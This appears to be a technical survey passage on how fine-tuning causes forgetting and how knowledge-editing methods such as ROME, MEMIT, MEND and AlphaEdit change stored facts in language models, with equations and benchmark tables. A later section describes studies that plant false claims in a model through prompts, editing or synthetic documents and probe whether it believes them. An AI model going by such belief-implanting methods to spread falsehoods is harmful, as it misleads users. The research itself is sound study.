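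Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with 8,000 facts that the model reliably knew and 8,000 that it never got right. In the first one or two passes through the data, Qwen 2.5 1.5B mostly learned the question format, and it correctly answered up to 93% of questions about a separate set of known facts. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy on that set fell by about 15 percentage points. Training only on known facts caused no such drop, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

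Which weights change makes a big difference:

| What the researchers trained | New facts learned | Separate known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

This fits the evidence that MLP layers store much of a model's factual knowledge. It also suggests that a developer who wants to teach a style of answering but no new facts can train only the attention layers.

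Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting: the model might learn to give an answer even when it hasn't learned the relevant fact, it might run out of capacity, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they taught the model invented facts about either random identifiers or plausible names. A million facts about identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, which is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause. Facts about plausible names caused increasing forgetting. For example, after learning that an invented city, Bergadena, is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

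If similar names interfere with each other, keeping the model's other answers steady should help. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a frozen copy as a "teacher", and continued with all the facts while minimising

next-token error + λ × KL(teacher, student).

The second term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much this counts. Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Penalising changes to the weights reduced the drop much less, as did LoRA, which left 78–84% of the known facts correct, compared with 91% for self-distillation. LoRA's better results in Jang and colleagues' test may therefore not carry over to other kinds of training.

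The danger is smaller in ordinary fine-tuning than in an experiment where half the facts are unknown. After standard training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 7.4 points below its peak on known facts but only 2.6 points below its starting score. With self-distillation, it finished 3.1 points above its starting score, and its responses to instructions were at least as good.

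## How does editing change a single stored fact?

Suppose a model answers that Cristiano Ronaldo was born in Lisbon, when he was born in Funchal. Planting a claim with synthetic documents takes about 20 million tokens of training text, which is a lot for correcting one fact. Knowledge editing tries to change only that fact. The user supplies a prompt and a new answer, and a program computes a small change to the weights, sometimes in under a second.

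### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers judge edits mainly by four measures. For Ronaldo's birthplace, they would be:

- Efficacy: the model completes "Cristiano Ronaldo was born in" with "Funchal".
- Generalisation: it gives the same answer to paraphrases, such as "What is Ronaldo's birthplace?"
- Locality, also called specificity: it still gives Lisbon for people who really were born there.
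- Portability: it draws on the new fact elsewhere, for instance by naming Madeira as the island of his birth.

How strict these measures are depends on the test questions. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested locality on random questions. For example, a new answer about Britain's prime minister should not affect the answer about Messi's team. Meng and colleagues, who developed the editing method ROME, found such questions uninformative. When they tried seven editing methods on zsRE, a set of factual questions, accuracy on unrelated facts stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% before editing.

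CounterFact is a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. Each comes with questions about similar subjects that share the old answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. Because the statements are false, an unedited model rarely gives them a higher probability than the true ones. CounterFact counts an edit as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, so a model that had broken down and ranked the two at random would still score about 50%.

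The papers that introduced the methods below did not measure portability directly. The closest measure is CounterFact's consistency score, which compares the edited model's text about a subject with Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists separate tests from 2023 of an edit's consequences.

### Editors that learn to edit

The obvious way to correct an answer is to fine-tune the model on it, but this often changes other answers too. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, instead trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to compute the weight change. It receives the question, the model's current answer and the desired answer. It also receives the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the desired answer. The hypernetwork learns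 to rescale this gradient so as to

minimise −log p_edited(new answer), subject to KL(original, edited) ≤ m.

The constraint keeps the edited model's output probabilities for other questions within a small distance m of the original ones.

De Cao and colleagues compared the hypernetwork with fine-tuning, using BART, a model with 139 million parameters. Fine-tuning all layers made every edit succeed but preserved only 67.6% of the other answers. The hypernetwork succeeded with 94.7% of edits and preserved 98.7% of the other answers. When they limited the size of the weight change instead of the change in output, the share preserved fell to 46.7%. A small change to the weights can therefore still cause a large change in behaviour. These edits were fairly easy, because the new answers were already likely outputs of BART.

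The hypernetwork mostly changed attention weights, although other evidence suggests that MLP layers store most facts. An edit can apparently succeed by changing how the model uses a fact, so its success doesn't prove that the edited weights stored the fact.

De Cao and colleagues' method worked poorly on larger models. Mitchell and colleagues developed MEND to make the task more manageable. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient of 100 million numbers, too many for a small network to process. But for a single token, this gradient is always the product of two vectors,

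∇W = δuᵀ,

where u is the layer's input and δ shows how the error depends on the layer's output. The two vectors contain only 20,000 numbers between them. MEND's small network turns them into new vectors ũ and δ̃, and the edit is

W' = W − α δ̃ũᵀ,

with a learned step size α. If the text has several tokens, MEND adds up their contributions. Before training, the network returns u and δ unchanged, so it starts out as ordinary fine-tuning. It then learns from example edits to minimise

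0.1 × (−log p_edited(new answer | paraphrase)) + KL(original, edited).

The second term again covers unrelated inputs. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with over 10 billion parameters.

Mitchell and colleagues edited how GPT-J continued Wikipedia passages. Their method, MEND, succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for fine-tuning and 1% for De Cao and colleagues' method. Its advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for question answering with the 11-billion-parameter T5, at 89% against 87%. MEND got worse with many simultaneous edits because it adds the separate changes together. On BART, its success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125.

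An edit can also generalise too far. After MEND corrected a small T5 model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model gave the same man's name for the vice president.

### ROME: treating a layer as a memory

Meng and colleagues calculated the weight change directly, without training on example edits. Causal tracing had suggested that middle MLP layers retrieve facts at the last token of the subject's name, so the researchers changed a matrix in one of those layers.

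An MLP layer's output is Wk, where k is the vector of all its neurons' activations and the columns of W are its value vectors. ROME treats k as the key for the subject and Wk as the information stored under it. A "key" now means the whole pattern of activations rather than one neuron's learned vector. The layer's weights satisfy WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the existing keys and the columns of V are the values stored under them.

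An edit to Ronaldo's birthplace takes three steps:

1. Find the key k*. Run the model on "Cristiano Ronaldo" after several short random texts, record the activations at the last token of his name, and average them.
2. Find a value v* that produces the new answer. Replace the layer's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjust it until the model completes "Cristiano Ronaldo was born in" with "Funchal". A second term in the optimisation keeps the predictions after "Cristiano Ronaldo is a" close to the original ones, so that he remains a footballer. The weights don't change in this step.
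3. Find a new matrix W' that returns v* for k* while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Only the third step changes the model. It requires the W' that minimises ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k* = v*. ROME assumes that the original W already gave the best fit to the existing keys and values, which means that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

With the new constraint, the best fit satisfies

W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ,

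where Λ is an unknown vector that enforces the constraint. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives

(W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, so W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Substituting this into W'k* = v* gives Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), and the complete edit is

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The vector v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The matrix C, the uncentred covariance of the keys, describes which directions are common among the other keys. Nobody has a list of every key in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors recorded while the model processed Wikipedia text.

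### A small example

Take a layer with two-dimensional keys and values:

C = I, W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], k* = (1, 1), v* = (0, 1).

The current output for k* is Wk* = (2, 1), so the output has to change by (−2, 0). Since C is the identity matrix, C⁻¹k* is just (1, 1), and the denominator is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The edit is therefore

W' = W + (−2, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ / 2 = [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

The new matrix returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 1), as intended. The effect on any other key depends on how much it overlaps with k*:

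| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, −1), at right angles to it | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0), partly overlapping | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

In general, the output for a key k changes by the fraction k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k* of the intended change. This fraction is zero for the key (1, −1) and one half for (1, 0). If Lisbon-born footballers have keys similar to Ronaldo's, changing his stored birthplace to Funchal may partly change theirs too.

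C can shift the damage to directions where few keys lie. Suppose that many keys lie near (1, 0), so that C = [[9, 0], [0, 1]]. The edit still stores v*, but the output for (1, 0) now changes only from (2, 0) to (1.8, 0). The output for the rarely used key (0, 1) changes much more, from (0, 1) to (−1.8, 1).

### How well ROME works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact statements in GPT-2 XL, making one edit at a time:

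| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| De Cao and colleagues' hypernetwork | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
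| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on both paraphrases and similar subjects. On zsRE, however, the two learned editors handled paraphrases better than ROME after training on that dataset. ROME took about two seconds per edit, while the learned editors took about a tenth of a second, after hours or days of training.

Text from the edited models is mixed evidence of portability, because the models used the new fact in other sentences but also invented details to go with it. After an edit that changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

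As the reversal curse would suggest, ROME edits work in only one direction. Changing a model's answer to which city the Space Needle is in doesn't change its answer to which landmark is in Seattle, so correcting both takes two edits.

A model may also process an edited fact in an unusual way. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL. Before the edit, "South" became the leading candidate for the next word at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" was already leading at layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit may add a strong new signal instead of correcting the stored fact in place.

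### Thousands of facts at once

ROME stores one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of V₁ are the values they should return, MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error on old and new facts together. The solution is

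W' = W + RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁.

R contains the difference between the desired output and the current output for each new fact. C is the average covariance of the keys, scaled by a constant that is typically 15,000. This constant sets how much weight the old facts get.

Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require each new value to be stored exactly. In the small example with C = I, it would change the output for (1, 1) from (2, 1) to (0.67, 1), two-thirds of the way to the target, but it would also change the output for (1, 0) less than ROME would.

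MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), which should disturb the model less than making one large change to a single layer. For each fact, it first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, recomputes the hidden states, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8.

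The 2022 paper tested MEMIT by adding 10,000 correct facts from zsRE to GPT-J. The edited model answered 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases correctly, up from about 26% on both. Accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, going from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored 21.0% on the new facts and reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 69.6% on the new facts. MEMIT's result for unrelated facts is only weak evidence of locality, because it was measured with the same random questions that had been so uninformative in the ROME tests.

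### Protecting other facts

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of old keys. If K₀ contains those keys, they look for a projection matrix P such that

PK₀ = 0.

For any change Δ, the edited matrix W + ΔP gives the same outputs as W for the old keys, since (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

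Suppose that every key we want to protect in the small example lies along (1, 0). The projection removes the part of the change that acts on this direction, which leaves room for an edit such as

W' = [[2, −2], [0, 1]].

This stores (0, 1) for k* and keeps the output for (1, 0) at exactly (2, 0). AlphaEdit also penalises large changes, so in practice it would store slightly less than the full value. If the protected keys also included (0, 1), no direction would be left for the edit, and it would be impossible.

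In real models, the keys of 100,000 sampled Wikipedia facts have at least a small component in nearly every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01, which means the keys use it very little. Their proof that an edit leaves the protected facts unchanged is exact only when those eigenvalues are zero, and it doesn't cover facts outside the sample.

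The full formula also protects the keys of earlier edits, Kₚ:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

In the 2024 tests, Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B:

| Editor | CounterFact: efficacy | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | zsRE: efficacy | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 31.9% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
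| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% | 31.3% | 18.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 94.5% | 91.1% | 32.6% |

ROME's scores on zsRE show that the model had almost stopped working, though its scores on CounterFact may look respectable. AlphaEdit did much better, but its scores on similar subjects still fell by over 20 points. Its advantage also depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6% for efficacy in the same kind of test, so AlphaEdit had almost no room to improve on that score.

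### Protecting the matrix itself

Anyone who corrects a model every week will eventually make thousands of edits in sequence, and their side effects add up. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, propose a filter called REVIVE that works with existing editors. Instead of protecting a sample of facts, it protects the most important parts of the original weight matrix, which it identifies through the singular value decomposition

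W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each term takes the input's component along one direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and writes the result along an output direction uᵢ. The researchers rebuilt the weight matrices of Llama 3 8B from only the dominant terms, those with the largest σᵢ, keeping 5% of the sum of all σᵢ. The model retained about 63% of its original performance on general language tests. Some of that performance may come from guessing, because the tests offer only two or three possible answers. Disturbing the dominant directions also did far more harm than disturbing other directions by the same amount.

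REVIVE takes the change ΔW that another editor proposes and filters it as follows:

1. Write the change in terms of the original directions, ΔW = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.
2. Find the smallest number k of leading terms whose σᵢ make up a chosen share τ of the total.
3. Set αᵢⱼ to zero if i or j is k or less, so that the edit neither reads from nor writes to a dominant direction.

In the small example, the dominant direction of W is (1, 0), and ROME's edit changes only the first component of the output. If REVIVE protected that direction, it would delete the whole edit. Real matrices have thousands of directions, so an editor can usually store the fact in the weaker ones.

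The main test used 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in 100 rounds of 100:

| Editor | CounterFact: paraphrases | Similar subjects | zsRE: efficacy | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 55.0% | 48.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6% | 62.2% | 83.5% | 79.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9% | 52.3% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1% | 60.2% | 93.4% | 89.3% |

REVIVE made a large difference to MEMIT on both datasets and to AlphaEdit on CounterFact. In a longer test with 20,000 CounterFact edits, it raised efficacy by an average of 75% relative to the same editors without it. But locality is still a problem, because even with REVIVE, Llama's accuracy on similar subjects fell by more than 27 points from 89.7% before any edits.

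Whether edits are made all at once or in rounds also matters. MEMIT scored 96.7% when it added 10,000 zsRE facts to GPT-J in a single batch, but only 0.1% in the REVIVE study, which made 10,000 zsRE edits to the same model in 100 rounds. The experiments may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that it is much safer to save up corrections and apply them together.

### Several facts about one subject

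A knowledge base can hold any number of separate triples about Apple. But in ROME and MEMIT the key depends only on the subject, so edits to Apple's chief executive and its headquarters have the same key but need different values. Because a matrix can return only one output for a key, the editor has to find a single value from which later layers can extract both answers.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that such combined edits are fragile. The edited models completed statements correctly but often failed when asked for the same facts through a question or an instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the value for a single fact could shift by about 93 units before the answer became unreliable, while a value that served several facts could shift by only 23. Rewording the prompt shifted the output by 26 on average.

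Liu and colleagues partly blame C, which is supposed to protect other facts. The formula uses its inverse, which magnifies small differences between keys in directions in which keys rarely point. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the average shift to 17. They argue that the replacement is safe because the keys of different subjects barely overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04. It may be safe for a few edits, but small overlaps could add up over thousands. C also covers words that aren't subject names.

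### Editing without a schema still takes a triple

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit require each edit request to be a triple of one subject, one relation and one new object. The relation doesn't have to come from a schema, because the editor only needs a prompt that expresses it. For example, someone could use ROME to change who "filled in for" Bob Dylan.

The format still imposes some of a schema's restrictions. MEMIT doesn't allow two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects, so a batch that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball can't also change it to soccer. This rule suits birthplaces but not "shares border with", since most countries have several neighbours. The request also has no separate field for dates, unlike an entry in some knowledge bases. An edit to "Ronaldo plays for" replaces the old answer, and keeping the fact that he played for Juventus would require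 another edit with a different prompt.

MEND and the hypernetwork from De Cao and colleagues are more flexible because they accept any input and desired output. MEND's tests included ten-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, which need not express a triple. But most of the evidence about editing facts comes from zsRE and CounterFact, which takes its entities from Wikidata and covers only about 34 relations. These tests therefore show little about how well editing works for relations that no schema contains.

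## Do edited facts hold up, and what do edits damage?

zsRE and CounterFact mostly test whether a model gives the edited fact itself. But if an edit changes Ronaldo's club from Juventus to Manchester United, the model should also name a different league and different teammates. These answers should hold in ordinary use, after many other edits, and when a user objects.

### Do the consequences change too?

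Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that relied on facts the model had known beforehand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL:

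| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has a new sibling | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
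| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row shows the most worrying result, that the model lost more than 60% of the correct answers it should have kept after the edit. ROME and MEMIT use a key that depends only on the subject, which may be why an edit to one fact about Prince interferes with other facts about him. Using another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, caused little trouble, with at least 86.8% of answers correct for every model and method.

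Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it beat the weight-editing method ROME by 29 points on average. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences, but often failed to when the new fact was edited into its weights.

Some of the expected answers are debatable, because many of the edits are false and their consequences aren't always clear. For example, if a random edit moves Messi to another team, it isn't clear whether he would also move house. Cohen and colleagues settled such questions with hand-written rules for 54 Wikidata relations. A relation that no schema contains, such as "filled in for", has no such rules, so its ripple effects are much harder to test.

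*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains. It has 3,000 cases with false edits, whose questions take two, three or four steps, and 1,868 cases based on real changes in the world, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025). On the real changes, every editor except fine-tuning stored the new facts in GPT-J almost perfectly, but the edited models did much worse on the multi-step questions than the unedited GPT-J. Having the model write out each step helped a lot, as the theory of multi-step recall would predict. Scores dropped further when the researchers made many edits at once.

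An edited model can get a multi-hop question wrong because the edit failed, because the edit damaged another fact in the chain, or because the model has trouble combining the facts. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these causes by also asking about each step on its own. A model can also reach the right final answer through wrong intermediate answers, so *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to be right.

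### When the model has to write its own answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. They made each edit separately, starting from the original model. After editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 38.5% of the questions it had got wrong, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

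Most of the difference arises because the usual tests use the right answer to help the model. In teacher forcing, the test program feeds the model the correct preceding tokens before each prediction. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with the wrong name still gets credit for predicting "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad". The program also cuts off the output when it is as long as the right answer. In real use, both kinds of help would require already knowing the answer.

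Yang and colleagues removed this help in stages, using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a side network.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
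| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

Feeding in the correct tokens had added about 8 points to ROME's score, and cutting off the answer had added about 23. When edited models were left to stop on their own, they often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing. One kept repeating Röntgen's name, and another wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A model that keeps repeating the right name has stored the fact in some sense, so the last row is a better measure of how usable the answers are than of whether the fact was stored.

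### How many edits can a model take?

When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the new answer at most 0.2% of the time. They used a refined version of ROME that handles keys more consistently, so problems with the early version alone don't explain the result. FT-M did better, at 23–53%, but models edited with it answered at most 20% of unrelated questions correctly.

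The usual measures can miss a complete collapse. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in sequence with five combinations of model and editor. Three of the five edited models fell to about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing among its four options would give:

- AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B (27.5%, compared with 62.75% before editing)
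- MEMIT on Mistral 7B (24.3%)
- LoRA with aggressive settings on Mistral 7B (21.3%)

Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. This is possible because edit success only compares the new answer with the old one.

The editors' settings came from published work, with one exception. To save computation, Anand estimated the covariance matrix C, which helps MEMIT protect other facts, from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. AlphaEdit used the same statistics, while LoRA doesn't use C. A poorer estimate may have contributed to two of the three collapses, although Qwen stayed at 60.5% after MEMIT edits that used the same sample size. In other studies, AlphaEdit held up much better with Llama 3, so it is hard to predict which combinations of editor and model will fail.

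Anand's main experiment tested whether edits affect a model's judgement of evidence about facts that nobody edited. It used 174 facts that Qwen had known reliably. For each question q and passage c, the score was

M = log P(other answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c).

A score far from zero means that the model strongly prefers one answer. If this confidence predicts accuracy well, a system can decline to answer when the score is close to zero. After 1,000 edits with a gentler version of LoRA, Qwen still scored 62.75% on MMLU, but its confidence predicted accuracy less well. The error rate in the most confident quarter of its decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. In another test, each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with the gentler LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT.

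To check whether any change to the weights would do this, Anand also changed them at random, which did almost no harm when the changes were the same size as LoRA's. But LoRA had also tripled the model's perplexity, from 9.8 to 29.0, and random changes that raised perplexity to 26.0 made confidence about four-fifths as unreliable as LoRA did. The evidence for an effect specific to editing is therefore stronger for MEMIT, which did about as much harm as LoRA while raising perplexity only to 11.5. The size of the effect is uncertain, since on Mistral it varied threefold with the order of the edits. The test with three documents is also harsher than ordinary retrieval, because every question came with misleading material.

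Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation for such collapses. A model's hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit changes a hidden state by cₖ in direction k, the relative change is

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ,

where n is the number of hidden states sampled and σₖ/√n is their typical size in that direction. A change of 0.02 is tiny where the typical size is 10, but it is twice the normal value where the typical size is 0.01. Over many edits, these distortions can add up.

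A large relative change isn't necessarily harmful, though. REVIVE's experiments suggest that disturbing the dominant directions of a weight matrix does more damage than disturbing weak ones. ROME and MEMIT had worse results at larger values of Rₖ, but the relationship was unclear for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

Their measurements are more convincing. As they edited the whole zsRE dataset into Llama 3.1 8B, ROME and MEND fell to nearly zero on every measure. With AlphaEdit, the model gave 69.5% of the new answers but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions about their consequences. A simple method that stored the edits as text and retrieved them when needed did better than every method that changed the model's parameters.

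A single edit can also break a model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's stored location for China to Antarctica, the model's perplexity rose 50-fold. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. The denominator in ROME's formula then takes an extreme value, which makes the change to the weights about a thousand times larger than normal. Equally false edits about Sri Lanka, whose name takes more than one token, and Germany, which came later in its prompt, did not cause this damage.

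### Does the model really accept the new fact?

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, use the term "surface compliance" for a model that writes the new answer when prompted but doesn't choose it over the old one in a multiple-choice question. They edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B with each of three editors. They then replaced the new answers with false ones, and finally edited the first set back in:

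| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses the false answer after the second round | Chooses the first new answer after the third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

Models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit show a clear gap between writing an edited fact and choosing it, while those edited with AlphaEdit show none. Surface compliance is therefore a problem with particular editors, not with editing in general. With AlphaEdit, however, the model's scores on general tests fell steadily as the edits accumulated.

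The gap also doesn't prove that the old fact survived. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose an "uncertain" option much more often than before editing, which could mean the edits damaged their ability to answer such questions at all.

The last two columns matter for facts that change more than once, such as the club of a footballer who returns to a former team. Editing the first answers back in never fully restored the original result, and with AlphaEdit the score stayed more than 20 points below the original.

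*Believe It or Not* tested how deeply a model accepts a false claim introduced through a prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic documents. The researchers planted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They gave the model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the claims, either by telling the model that its training had included something false or by having Claude argue against the claim for four turns.

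When the claim was in its prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Claims edited in with AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of test. Claims learned from synthetic documents usually passed both, except when they contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

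The researchers also looked for signs of belief in the hidden states. An ordinary truth probe classified most claims from prompts and documents as true. They then trained a stricter probe to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, and it failed only on the most plausible claims from synthetic documents. Even when this probe succeeds, it may be detecting some other trace of the training rather than disbelief.

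The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Each claim came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to split into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, while the synthetic documents could contain the whole story many times. The results are good evidence that AlphaEdit is unsuitable for planting a complicated story, but weaker evidence about how well it corrects a simple fact such as a birthplace.

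### Finding a fact and changing it are different problems

Causal tracing guided the design of ROME. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at several layers with how well ROME worked at those layers.

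The tracing effect was almost unrelated to ROME's success. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

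This confirms that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. ROME's success is therefore poor evidence that middle MLP layers store facts, but this doesn't refute causal tracing, which measures where the hidden states carry information about the answer.

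Tracing can give different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings and got layers 12, 16 and 20. This is one of only a few examples, which they chose by hand, but an editing method that relies on tracing would have to pick one of those layers.

### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunities to return to the old fact. Ren and colleagues edited a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. After a single edit, the model gave the new answer 43% of the time with AlphaEdit and 36% with ROME, compared with 85% when it instead retrieved the new fact as text. Sometimes the edited model predicted the right next token but then reasoned its way back to the outdated answer, or invented an explanation to make the new one fit.

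Edits can also damage reasoning. Ten ROME edits lowered this model's accuracy on mathematics problems by an average of 2.7 points, and 100 edits lowered it to nearly zero. AlphaEdit caused very little loss even after 100 edits.

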